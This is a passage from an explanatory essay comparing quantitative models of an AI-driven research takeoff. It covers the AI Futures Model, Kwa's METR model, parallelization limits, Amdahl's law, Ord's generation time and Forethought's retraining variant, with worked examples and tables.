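4. Experiment throughput: X = (w · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1−w) · (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155
5. Software progress: dS/dt = T · X · S^(1−β), where T is research taste

In the first step, η is the amount of coding AI does per unit of computing power. It is zero for a task AI can't do yet and rises with effective compute once AI can do it.

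The second step is a CES function with ρ = −2, which means an elasticity of substitution of one third, so extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. If AI can do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts and all the human coders move to the other half, those remaining tasks get twice as much human labour as before, and total coding labour rises about 2.8-fold. AI would have to take over about 95% of the tasks to raise total coding labour a hundredfold.

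The third step applies the parallel penalty, with λ = 0.5. The fourth applies a milder penalty to experiment compute, so that doubling the chips counts as about 1.6 times the compute, and then combines it with coding labour. Finally, the model multiplies the result by research taste.

Only some of the model's values rest on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the others as intuitive guesses.

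### A hundred times the coding labour

Suppose a company gets 100 times as much coding labour while its experiment compute and research taste stay the same. To calculate the effect on research speed, we need w, the weight on compute, which we can estimate from the CES function's ceiling, w^(1/ρ). The ceiling is how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, and Kwa's summary gives it a 90% range of 2.0 to 201. The geometric mean of those endpoints is about 20, which makes w about 0.63.

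This weight also implies that cutting experiment compute tenfold would lower throughput to about 0.38 times its current level, close to the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland used in their earlier forecast.

| Stage | Calculation | Multiple of today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labour | Assumed | 100 |
| Serial coding labour | 100^0.5 | 10 |
| Experiment throughput | (0.63 + 0.37 · 10^−0.155)^(1/−0.155) | 2.1 |
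| Research effort, with taste unchanged | 2.1 · 1 | 2.1 |
| Initial pace of software progress | Same as research effort | 2.1 |

A hundredfold increase in coding labour therefore only about doubles the pace of progress. If we keep ρ the same and choose w to match either end of the ceiling's range, the pace rises to between 1.2 and 3.3 times today's. Another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times today's coding labour, would raise the pace from 2.1 to 3.9 times today's.

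Under Kokotajlo's own settings, the model reaches roughly this point in May 2030. In a footnote, he finds that when serial coding labour has risen about tenfold, which takes about a hundredfold rise in coding labour, the AI's research taste equals that of the median researcher at an AI company.

Kwa doubted that a CES function would still hold with so much labour, because the estimates behind it came from asking people about changes such as having ten times the compute. Superhuman researchers might learn to run experiments with less compute, or coordinate well enough to reduce the parallel penalty. One of the authors agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different penalties. Lifland also writes in the announcement that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The model doesn't allow for this, which is one reason he expects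 a somewhat faster takeoff than it predicts.

Kwa also asked why the model gives fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and AI coders, when a company could choose the best division. An author replied that the best division was hard to define. For example, a company that wanted the best model at the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments first and then switch entirely to training. The author also suspected that the model's division was not ideal, and that moving a chip from coding to experiments would therefore change the pace of progress. That seems especially likely in our example, because extra coding adds so little by then. A real company would probably move some of those chips, and its progress would more than double.

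### What happens to thinking speed

The model tracks only how much coding AI does with a given amount of computing power, so serial coding labour, despite its name, does not measure how fast any AI thinks. If the same chips could run either ten AI coders at human speed or one at ten times human speed, η and everything that follows from it would be the same in both cases. The square root converts the total into an equivalent speed-up for the existing staff, as if all the extra labour came from additional coders.

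If speed escaped the parallel penalty, as it does in Forethought's formula, the result would depend on how the company got its hundredfold increase:

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Pace in the AI Futures Model | Pace if speed escapes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 10 | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 100 | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |

Treating faster coders as more coders can therefore understate the gain from their speed by a factor of nearly two in this example. The error is limited because experiment compute already holds back progress so much. The choice between copies and speed matters more in Forethought's formula, which has no ceiling.

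The model also leaves out the time that faster researchers would spend waiting for results, because it includes the amount of experiment compute but not how long each experiment takes. Kokotajlo writes in a footnote to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he wants to think more about "serial speed bottlenecks", since the model currently assumes experiment compute will be the limit. Modelling speed properly could therefore make the forecast faster or slower.

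It's also easy to confuse speed with quantity when putting survey results into the model. In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project began estimating when coding will be fully automated partly from coding uplift, which it describes as how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift is about 2, and in the median case the full model reaches an Automated Coder at an uplift of 32. The project has elsewhere described uplift as equivalent to having more engineers. With the weight used above, research would go about 1.8 times as fast if 32 means 32 times as many engineers, and about 2.9 times as fast if it means that each engineer works 32 times as fast.

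METR (2026) also uses an exponent of 0.5, in a note on how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic, but that exponent is the share of time researchers spend coding. It therefore isn't evidence about the right parallel penalty. If AI lets researchers produce 8 times as much code and they spend half their time coding, METR's Cobb-Douglas formula makes their research output 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high.

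### Why research taste matters so much

Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from 10 of them. Hiring more coders won't help much if the chips are already busy. But if its researchers got better at choosing experiments, they might learn something useful from 30 of the 100. In the model, research taste is the value of each experiment. It multiplies throughput after the parallel penalty and the CES function are applied, so neither can reduce its effect.

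The model measures taste relative to the median human researcher, whose taste is set to 1. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. As AI improves, it replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's overall taste is the average across humans and AI.

This makes the gains small at first. In our example, with Kokotajlo's settings, AI taste has reached the human median. Replacing the weaker half of the researchers then raises the company's average taste by only about 12%, which takes the pace of research from 2.1 to about 2.4 times today's. Once AI matches the 99.9th percentile, average taste is about 3.4 times as high as with only humans, and the pace is about 7.3 times today's. To reach that pace through coding alone, the company would need about nine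 million times today's coding labour.

After that, AI taste can keep rising with effective compute. Better software gives AI better taste, and better taste speeds up software progress. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and the compute for training and experiments is fixed, T is proportional to S^m. Once coding labour adds little, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates through taste alone if m > β. In the AI Futures Model, this is called a taste-only singularity. The condition has the same form as λ > β in the standard equation, but it doesn't depend on λ.

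The numbers in a footnote's calculation for the median case fit β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. Each doubling of the pace of research then takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before, so taste alone doesn't sustain acceleration. But the uncertainty is large, and successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the median case of the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

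These simulations produce the fastest takeoffs. In the others, AI can still become far more capable than people, because the company's supply of chips keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. Kwa reports that the median simulation takes five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, defined in the model as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. After allowing for things the model omits, Lifland put the median at two years and Kokotajlo put it at one and a half.

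### Evidence about taste

The case for a fast takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI gains research taste, and there is little direct evidence about that. The AI Futures Model originally based its estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. Its 2026 update also draws on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Those tasks may be easier for AI than choosing a research direction whose value becomes clear only months later.

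Partly because of this evaluation, the AI Futures Project reports new values for two inputs:

| | Research taste slope | Taste of a top researcher, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 |

The slope is the number of standard deviations AI taste moves up the human range for a given amount of progress. These small differences matter because the median case was already close to the threshold. If the earlier 20% lengthening corresponds to the values in the first row, and β stays at 0.315, Lifland's new values would make each doubling about 7% longer than the last, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's would make each one about 8% and 11% shorter, respectively. Their disagreement about taste would then be enough to change whether taste alone makes progress accelerate.

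In the same update, the AI Futures Project began to explicitly simulate the leading model's training run. Better algorithms don't improve an AI's taste until a company has trained a model with them, and allowing for this delay makes takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead also gives a 25% probability to unknown delays that would make it take at least six months to get from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

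Readers questioned the equation for taste as well as its values. One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that taste is knowledge about which experiments are likely to be informative, and that people can only get it by running experiments or learning from someone who has. AI could read every textbook and interview every expert, but this would help only once. As research moved on to unfamiliar problems, that knowledge would become less useful and AI would have to run new experiments to replace it. The reader suspected that thinking longer before each experiment would soon stop helping.

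If this is right, research taste is still partly limited by compute, because a company with too few chips would also get less of the experience that improves taste. In the model's terms, the growth of T would depend on X as well as on effective compute. A different reader pointed out that the same connection could speed up progress before AI takes over, since researchers whose code is written for them can run more experiments and learn faster from the results. How much either effect matters depends on how well taste carries over from one scale or research area to another, which researchers could test directly.

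Kwa also questioned what happens at extreme levels of research taste. If the human pattern continues, someone nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas about 50 times as valuable as the median person's, and he had no idea whether that was realistic. One of the authors replied that the full model limits taste so that it grows more slowly than this, and that an exponential seems to fit the human range. The author cited a survey of 12 people in which the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top as across the upper half of the range, but cautioned against putting much weight on it. The survey also isn't evidence about AI far beyond human ability.

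Kwa also thought averaging might understate the influence of the best people, who can set the direction for a whole company. The author agreed that another way of combining researchers might be better, but said a faithful version would have to give each human and AI its own experiment budget. If the best humans already set the direction, today's overall taste is higher than the average suggests, and AI would add less by matching them.

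### Kwa's model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He thought that the AI Futures Model was hard to understand and depended too much on how METR's measurements of task length would continue. His equation for software progress is

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^p · C^q · S^(1−β)

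Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponent p measures the immediate benefit of extra labour, as in Forethought's doubling-time rule, and q is the corresponding exponent for compute. (Kwa writes them as α and ζ.) Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if f is 0.5, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour.

The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve:

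f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v · ln(C · S/E)))

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises after that. Kwa's range for v means that effective compute has to grow by somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times for AI to go from half of the tasks to 73% of them.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's METR model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Weak substitutes for one another | No substitution |
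| Automation | AI can eventually do all coding | AI approaches 100% of research tasks but never reaches it |
| Parallel labour | Square root, before combining with compute | A single exponent, p |
| Labour and compute | CES, ρ = −0.155 | Cobb-Douglas |
| Research taste | Separate multiplier | None |

At 99% automation, the people who remain are spread over a hundredth of the tasks, so L/(1−f) is 100 times L, the same increase as in the worked example. Under Kwa's ranges, p is between about 0.1 and 0.35, which would make research 1.6 to 5 times as fast. With the middle values, p is about 0.21 and research goes 2.6 times as fast, not far from the 2.1 above.

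Thinking speed plays almost no role in this model. Kwa assumes that AI is always fast enough, or numerous enough, that its tasks never hold up the rest of the research. Doubling its speed would therefore do nothing, because the research would still have to wait for humans to do their part.

METR's summary gives late 2032 as the median date for more than 99% automation of AI research, although its later discussion gives mid-2032. A simple hand calculation comes close. Kwa assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Using the middle of his ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute, which would take a little under six years at that pace. The full model also includes improvements getting harder to find, compute growth slowing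 after 2029, and automation speeding up research. Their net effect is to delay the date by about a year.

Much of the growth in research output comes from compute. By 2035, output in most of Kwa's simulations is 300 to 3,000 times today's. His assumptions imply roughly a thousandfold increase in compute by then, which at the middle value of q would raise output more than a hundredfold by itself. In his average simulation, compute per human or AI coder falls because automation adds so much parallel labour. But each extra unit of parallel labour adds so little output that, once he applies the exponents, compute's contribution rises relative to labour's.

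Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't use Cobb-Douglas, given that the plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland's reason was roughly that under Cobb-Douglas, infinite compute would produce infinite progress even with the same number of researchers. Kwa found this less implausible than Lifland did, and argued that the choice hardly matters because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models.

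One of the AI Futures Model's authors objected that the ratio changes by much more in their model, where AI can automate coding completely. With the weight from the worked example, each of them is right about his own model. With 100 times the coding labour, the CES function gives a pace of 2.1 and Cobb-Douglas gives 2.4. With a million times the labour, they give 6.1 and 13.

The same author thought that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would do 99% of AI research before 2040. Kwa replied that his own view was more uncertain than the model's output. He had built the model and written it up in about 15 hours, and he did not put much weight on the exact dates. Another reader added a limit on how well labour and compute can replace each other. This delayed the result by perhaps two years, though the reader had expected it to matter a great deal. The assumed shape of the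 automation curve and the growth of compute made more difference.

Kwa's model has no term for research taste, so he regards it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast takeoff will go afterwards. The model suggests that AI could do nearly all AI research by the early 2030s even if the AI Futures Model is wrong about taste. If superhuman taste does make research many times more efficient, progress from then on could be much faster than his equation predicts.

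## Setting limits on parallel work and on cycle time

In the models so far, a company with enough researchers and chips could make progress as fast as it liked, because with a constant exponent each extra researcher adds less than the last but always adds something. Suppose 100 engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in a year. With λ = 0.6, the equation implies that about 7.4 billion engineers, nearly the population of the world, could do it in ten minutes.

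Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a factory like this one to argue that the assumption is implausible. Engineers have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds, and they can't do all the rounds at once with today's tools. Better tools might help. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, for example, engineers could test many changes in parallel.

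### How many researchers a company can use

Trammell's argument starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, staff and materials can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do the same things twice. Doubling its research inputs might not double its research output, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. The extra inputs help only if the company can divide research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

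Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example. Effective research input is then the smaller of the research input a company has and the amount its current parallelization technology can absorb. Any researchers beyond that amount add nothing until the technology improves.

Unlimited chips wouldn't remove the limit on parallel work. Even if each parameter were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible ten-trillion-parameter models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and their choices depend on earlier results. Many experiments also consist of computations that have to run one after another. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other advance.

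A limit on parallel work can also be gradual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, so that each addition to the population has less work it can do in parallel. The logarithmic formula discussed earlier has a similar effect.

Computer engineers have long used another formula, Amdahl's law, in which a fixed share of the work can't be divided. Kale (2019), in *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture*, gives the example of a program that is 99% parallelizable but runs only about 50 times as fast on 100 machines. The table compares these approaches. Its last column assumes that a company can use at most 100 times as many researchers as it has today.

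| Researchers, relative to today | Constant exponent, λ = 0.6 | Logarithm, matched to λ = 0.6 today | Amdahl's law, 5% indivisible | λ = 0.6, with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 times | 16 | 3.8 | 17 | 16 |
| 10,000 times | 250 | 6.5 | 20 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4,000 | 9.3 | 20 | 16 |

Three of the four formulas give nearly the same pace of progress with 100 times as many researchers, but with a million times as many, the formula with a constant exponent predicts progress at least 200 times as fast as the others. Evidence from groups of moderate size could therefore fit several of these formulas and still leave the forecast for much larger groups very uncertain.

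### When the limit itself improves

Trammell doesn't treat the limit as permanent, since research can improve parallelization technology too. He distinguishes three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, it never holds them back and the usual models apply.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
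3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

We can see roughly where the boundaries lie by adding a limit to Forethought's equation. This is a simplified version in the notation used here, and Trammell's own model is more general. Let P be the amount of AI labour that current parallelization technology can absorb. With experiment compute fixed,

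growth rate of S ∝ min(L, P)^p · S^(−β)

Suppose that P doubles θ times whenever software doubles. L doubles once, so the technology just keeps up when θ = 1. If θ is below 1 and the limit already binds, the growth rate is proportional to S^(pθ−β), so progress accelerates only if θ is greater than β/p. This threshold equals 1/r, where r is the returns to software research.

The next table uses p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, as in the earlier example where each doubling of software took 88% as long as the last.

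| Case | Condition | Example | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelization technology keeps up | θ ≥ 1 | θ = 1 | 88% |
| It falls behind, but progress accelerates | 1/r < θ < 1 | θ = 0.7 | 94% |
| Growth is exponential | θ = 1/r | θ = 0.4 | 100% |
| Progress slows down | θ < 1/r | θ = 0.2 | 104% |

In the earlier example, the doublings took at most 97 days in total. With θ = 0.7, they would take about 190. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, progress would accelerate only if θ exceeded 0.83, so a much smaller lag in parallelization technology would prevent acceleration.

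This changes what we can learn from past growth rates. An r below 1 would still rule out a software explosion on fixed inputs, as in the usual models, but an r above 1 would no longer establish one, because we would also need to know θ. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers was the bigger problem. If so, we can learn little from historical data about what happens when researchers are abundant.

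When the limit binds also depends on how far below it a company starts. Trammell expects that automation could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers a company can use, because AI copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. If θ = 0.7 and the jump left room for 1,000 times as much labour as the company had, software could double about 33 times before the limit began to bind. With room for only ten times as much, the limit would bind after about 11 doublings. A large enough jump could therefore make the limit irrelevant until software had little room left to improve.

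Coordination might also be an easier problem than waiting for experiments if AI researchers could exchange their internal states directly instead of writing notes to one another.

Trammell also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Each AI could become more capable, and AI researchers presumably won't leave to found a competitor. A company might also overcome the blind spots that copies share today by making its AIs think more differently from one another than people do. A limit on useful copies therefore matters less in a model such as the AI Futures Model, where much of the later acceleration comes from research taste.

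Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start mostly duplicating work or getting in one another's way. The experiments with agent teams described earlier did something similar.

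Trammell would also measure how far that point moves when researchers invest in better coordination tools, which we need to know to estimate θ. He has also suggested looking at the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently, people could have discovered them at the same time, but if many work only in combination, people probably had to discover them in order.

### Steps that take a fixed time

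A company that already has as many AI researchers as it can use could still use its spare chips to run those researchers faster. The time that experiments take would then limit the gains from faster thinking.

Amdahl's law works for this too. If f is the share of a research cycle that nobody can shorten, and everything else goes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1−f)/s)

In this section, f is the fraction of the cycle time that is fixed, not the automated fraction in Kwa's model. If f is 0.2 and the rest of the cycle goes 30 times as fast, the whole cycle goes 4.4 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the cycle would go only five times as fast. In the first section's example of ten weeks of thinking and a four-week training run, f is 0.29, so the cycle can go at most 3.5 times as fast.

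Forethought's power law instead gives 30^0.5, or about 5.5, for the same increase in speed. The two numbers are fairly close, but only because 30 is near the point where the formulas cross.

| Speed of thinking | Power law, s^0.5 | Fixed share of 20% | Fixed share of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 16 times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 30 times | 5.5 | 4.4 | 12 |
| 100 times | 10 | 4.8 | 17 |
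| 1,000 times | 32 | 5.0 | 20 |

A forecast that uses a fixed waiting time can be faster than one that uses a power law. If waiting takes up only 5% of the cycle, Amdahl's law gives more than twice the power law's speedup at 30 times human speed. A modeller also has to know why researchers are waiting. If they are waiting for other people's experiments to free up chips, the power law's weight on compute already accounts for the delay, and adding the waiting share f would count it twice. But if an experiment takes a week on any number of chips, the power law leaves out that delay.

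The ceiling's effect on Forethought's total speed-up of 15 depends on what the extra copies do. If they can start other useful projects, they might still contribute their factor of 2.8, for a total of about 12. If all progress depends on a single chain of experiments, the copies can only shorten the thinking time that faster thinking has already shortened, and the total can't exceed 5.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole. If AI makes 40% of scientific work 90 times as fast, science as a whole gets only about 65% faster. (Duraisamy's f is the share that AI can speed up, the opposite of the f used here.) He calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay in proportion. That's a big assumption for AI research, because researchers who think 30 times as fast would have a strong reason to replace a month-long experiment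 with several day-long ones, even if each was less informative.

Amdahl's law also gives a possible answer to Greenblatt and Lifland's argument about slow aliens. Suppose 20% of our research cycle is a fixed wait for experiments, and the aliens wait just as long but think a fiftieth as fast as we do. Speeding up their thinking to our level would make their research about 40 times as fast, while speeding up ours by another factor of 50 would make our research only 4.6 times as fast.

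If the aliens measured their own waiting time, they would find that it was only 0.5% of their cycle and could correctly predict that faster thinking would help them a lot. A company could estimate f the same way, from its records of when researchers finished preparing each experiment, when the result arrived, and whether they had anything else useful to do in between.

### A minimum time between AI generations

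Waiting also delays the feedback from better AI to faster research, because a company often has to design, train and deploy a new model before it benefits from an improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle of this feedback loop takes the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

In the example that takes at most 97 days, the equation makes software infinitely good on about the 97th day, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and Forethought's ceiling on software rules it out. But he points out that the equation also relies on infinitely many rounds of feedback in a finite time, which can't happen either.

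Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation. A finite number of generations can't produce an infinite improvement, because each one adds only a finite amount. Ord therefore proves that a singularity needs both of these conditions:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- The improvements from successive generations add up without limit.

If each generation takes half as long as the last, starting at half a year, infinitely many of them fit into one year. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. A singularity therefore requires generations to shorten fast enough, however large the improvement in each one.

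Ord traces an early version of the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would design the chips they ran on. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The whole series of doublings would take four years. In this example the researchers get faster instead of more numerous, and only their thinking speed determines how long a generation takes. Ord notes that a real chip company would also need more and more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can make a new generation of chips.

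He thinks a lower limit on generation time is particularly likely. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions and tools around it, may take seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else about the AI changes. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Once generation time reaches a floor, the growth path depends on what each generation adds. A fixed amount gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible, in which case an explosion would have four phases:

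1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at today's pace.
2. AI does more of the research and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. AI approaches the limits of what is possible, and progress levels off.

Suppose that in the 97-day example each generation doubles the software level once and must take at least a week. The first four doublings would take about 38 days, and each later one would take a week. By day 97 the company would have completed 12 doublings, making its software about 4,000 times as good. With a minimum of one day, it would have completed 27. Either minimum keeps the software level finite, but a 4,000-fold improvement in about three months is still an extremely fast takeoff.

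The result depends just as much on how large each generation's improvement is. A company that took four weeks per generation but got four doublings from each would also average one doubling a week. This is why Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. A modeller who sets a minimum doubling time also limits how much a company can improve in one generation, which is a much stronger assumption.

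A floor on generation time could reduce the advantage of speed over numbers. Until generation time reaches it, faster researchers can finish each generation sooner. After that, they can only try to make the next generation better, and additional copies can help with that too. Faster researchers could still work through a longer chain of reasoning between experiments, so speed would keep some of its advantage.

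For a continuous model, Ord suggests a simpler way to include the delay, which is to make today's progress depend on the software level one generation ago. If f(S) stands for whatever growth equation the modeller was already using, the new version is

dS/dt at time t = f(S at time t − T)

If T is fixed, growth can be faster than exponential, but there is no singularity. The modeller can also let T shrink as software improves, down to a minimum.

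Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. He also stresses that an explosion without a singularity could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, society would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Spending software gains on shorter training runs

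In a variant of its main simulation, Forethought also considers the time needed to train new models. If progress keeps getting faster, training runs have to get shorter or they will hold it back. The variant assumes that each time the pace of progress doubles, the company must halve the length of its training runs. This uses up one doubling of software that would otherwise have made its AI more productive.

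If the pace would normally double after N doublings of software, it now doubles after N + 1. The rule for doubling times keeps its form, but with a smaller exponent:

new exponent = old exponent / (1 + |old exponent|)

The old exponent is p(1/r − 1), although the paper's final formula has λ in place of the p used in the steps leading up to it. With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, the exponent goes from −0.18 to about −0.15. Each doubling then takes 90% as long as the last instead of 88%, and the limit on the total time rises from 97 days to 114.

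Forethought ran its simulation with and without the change:

| Result | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining hardly affects the results, and if anything it makes the most extreme outcomes slightly more likely. Some of the difference may be chance, since Forethought's main results, which also leave out retraining, are 57% and 18%, compared with 56% and 17% in this table. But several features of the equations may also explain why the effect is small.

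The pace of progress doesn't double very often. In the earlier example with a ceiling 40 doublings away, it rises about 7.4-fold before it starts to fall, or about 5.8-fold with the new exponent. The needed shortening of training runs, about sixfold, uses up only two or three of the 24 software doublings in that period. A much larger adjustment comes when full automation first makes progress eight times as fast, but Forethought says its estimate of this initial speed-up already allows for training time.

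The change also makes progress slow down more gradually. The variant assumes that as progress slows, the company can let its training runs get longer again and use the savings to improve its AI. Suppose r has fallen to 0.3 because software is close to its ceiling. Each doubling would normally take 62% longer than the last, but in the variant it takes only 33% longer. Since r falls to zero in every simulation, the change eventually reduces the slowdown in all of them. This probably explains why the variant makes ten years of progress in one year slightly more likely.

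Most importantly, the variant has no minimum length for a training run. A company can always halve its training time by giving up one doubling of software, whether its runs take a month or an hour. Ord, however, expects training times to reach a limit that further improvements can't lower. If a run took 30 days when AI first automated research and could never take less than 15, the variant's assumption would allow the pace to double only once. Progress could accelerate further only if each run produced a larger improvement. So the small effect Forethought found shows only that training time matters little when software improvements can keep shortening it.

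### Simulating research teams step by step

A single equation has trouble showing how waiting and thinking overlap. *Pseudocode for the model* instead describes a simulation of individual experiments and the teams that run them. It's an unsigned, unfinished draft that links to code in a GitHub account called uvafan and still has placeholders for its main findings and for "very strong caveats". It is useful as an example of how to build such a model, but not as evidence about how fast takeoff would be.

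The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own times for designing the experiment, designing the software, writing the code, running it and analysing the results, and its own effect on algorithmic efficiency. Ten research teams then work through the pool as follows:

1. A team draws a few experiments at random and picks the one with the largest gain for the working time it needs. A team with better research taste draws more experiments to choose from.
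2. The team does the design and coding, then starts the run.
3. While the experiment runs, the team can prepare another, as long as it has no more than three running at once.
4. When a run finishes, the team analyses the results and the company's algorithms improve.
5. Better algorithms and a growing supply of chips speed up the teams' design, coding and analysis, according to a schedule that the modeller chooses.

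Running time is the exception, because better AI doesn't make the computation itself faster. Better monitoring can still reduce the time a team has to spend on a run.

Suppose, as in the first section, that each experiment needs ten weeks of thinking and four weeks of running. At human speed, a team finishes one experiment about every ten weeks, because it can work on the next one during the run. At 30 times human speed, the thinking takes a third of a week, and the team can keep three experiments running almost all the time. It then finishes about seven times as many experiments in the same period. If each experiment depended on the last, the work would go only 3.2 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

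The limit of three experiments at a time caps the increase at 7.5 times, however fast the team thinks. A limit of six would raise the cap to 15 times. According to the draft, the limit should probably rise over time, but it doesn't yet do so in the model. A real company could raise it by buying more chips or running smaller experiments, so a finished model would have to link the limit to experiment compute.

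The simulation also leaves out one of the main reasons why faster researchers and more researchers have different effects, which is that experiments can depend on earlier results. In the simulation, every experiment is available from the start, and each success multiplies the company's efficiency in the same way regardless of what came before. The simulation includes the delays within each experiment, but leaving out the dependence between experiments makes additional teams look more useful than they would be if later discoveries needed earlier ones.

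A modeller could fix this by making some experiments available only after others have succeeded. The history of NanoGPT improvements could help them decide how many of these dependencies to include, at least for small language models.

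## Testing how far the forecast moves

The simplest way to test a takeoff model is to change one input, hold the others fixed and see how much the forecast moves. The result depends partly on what the modeller holds fixed. For example, the parallelization exponent λ can affect the size of the initial speed-up, whether progress accelerates afterwards and how quickly the pace changes. A modeller who varies λ in only one of these calculations will understate its importance.

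### The initial speed-up

ASARA has 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the formula for its initial speed-up simplifies to 30^(α(1+λ)). The table covers weights on labour from 0.3 to 0.7, roughly the range discussed so far, and the usual range for λ. Its last two rows replace Cobb-Douglas with a CES function that gives labour and compute equal weight.

| Compute term | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.75 |
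|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.3 | 4.2 times | 5.1 times | 6.0 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.5 | 11 times | 15 times | 20 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.7 | 28 times | 45 times | 64 times |
| CES, ρ = −0.155 | 7.0 times | 8.7 times | 10 times |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 3.4 times | 3.5 times | 3.6 times |

With α = 0.5, raising λ from its lowest value to its highest nearly doubles the speed-up. With λ = 0.6, raising α from its lowest value to its highest multiplies the speed-up by about nine. The weight on labour, α, matters more because it applies to both copies and speed, whereas λ applies only to copies. To match the effect of that change in α, λ would have to rise by about 1.3, which is more than the full distance from 0 to 1.

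λ also matters less when compute is harder to replace. At ρ = −0.5, ASARA is already close to the ceiling of 4, so a milder parallel penalty adds almost nothing. We can see something similar in the AI Futures Model, using the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in coding labour. Changing its exponent on coding labour from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the pace from 2.1 to 1.9 times today's, and changing it to 0.75 raises the pace to 2.9. The model's 90% range for the ceiling on extra coding labour moves the same result from 1.2 to 3.3.

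### Whether progress accelerates

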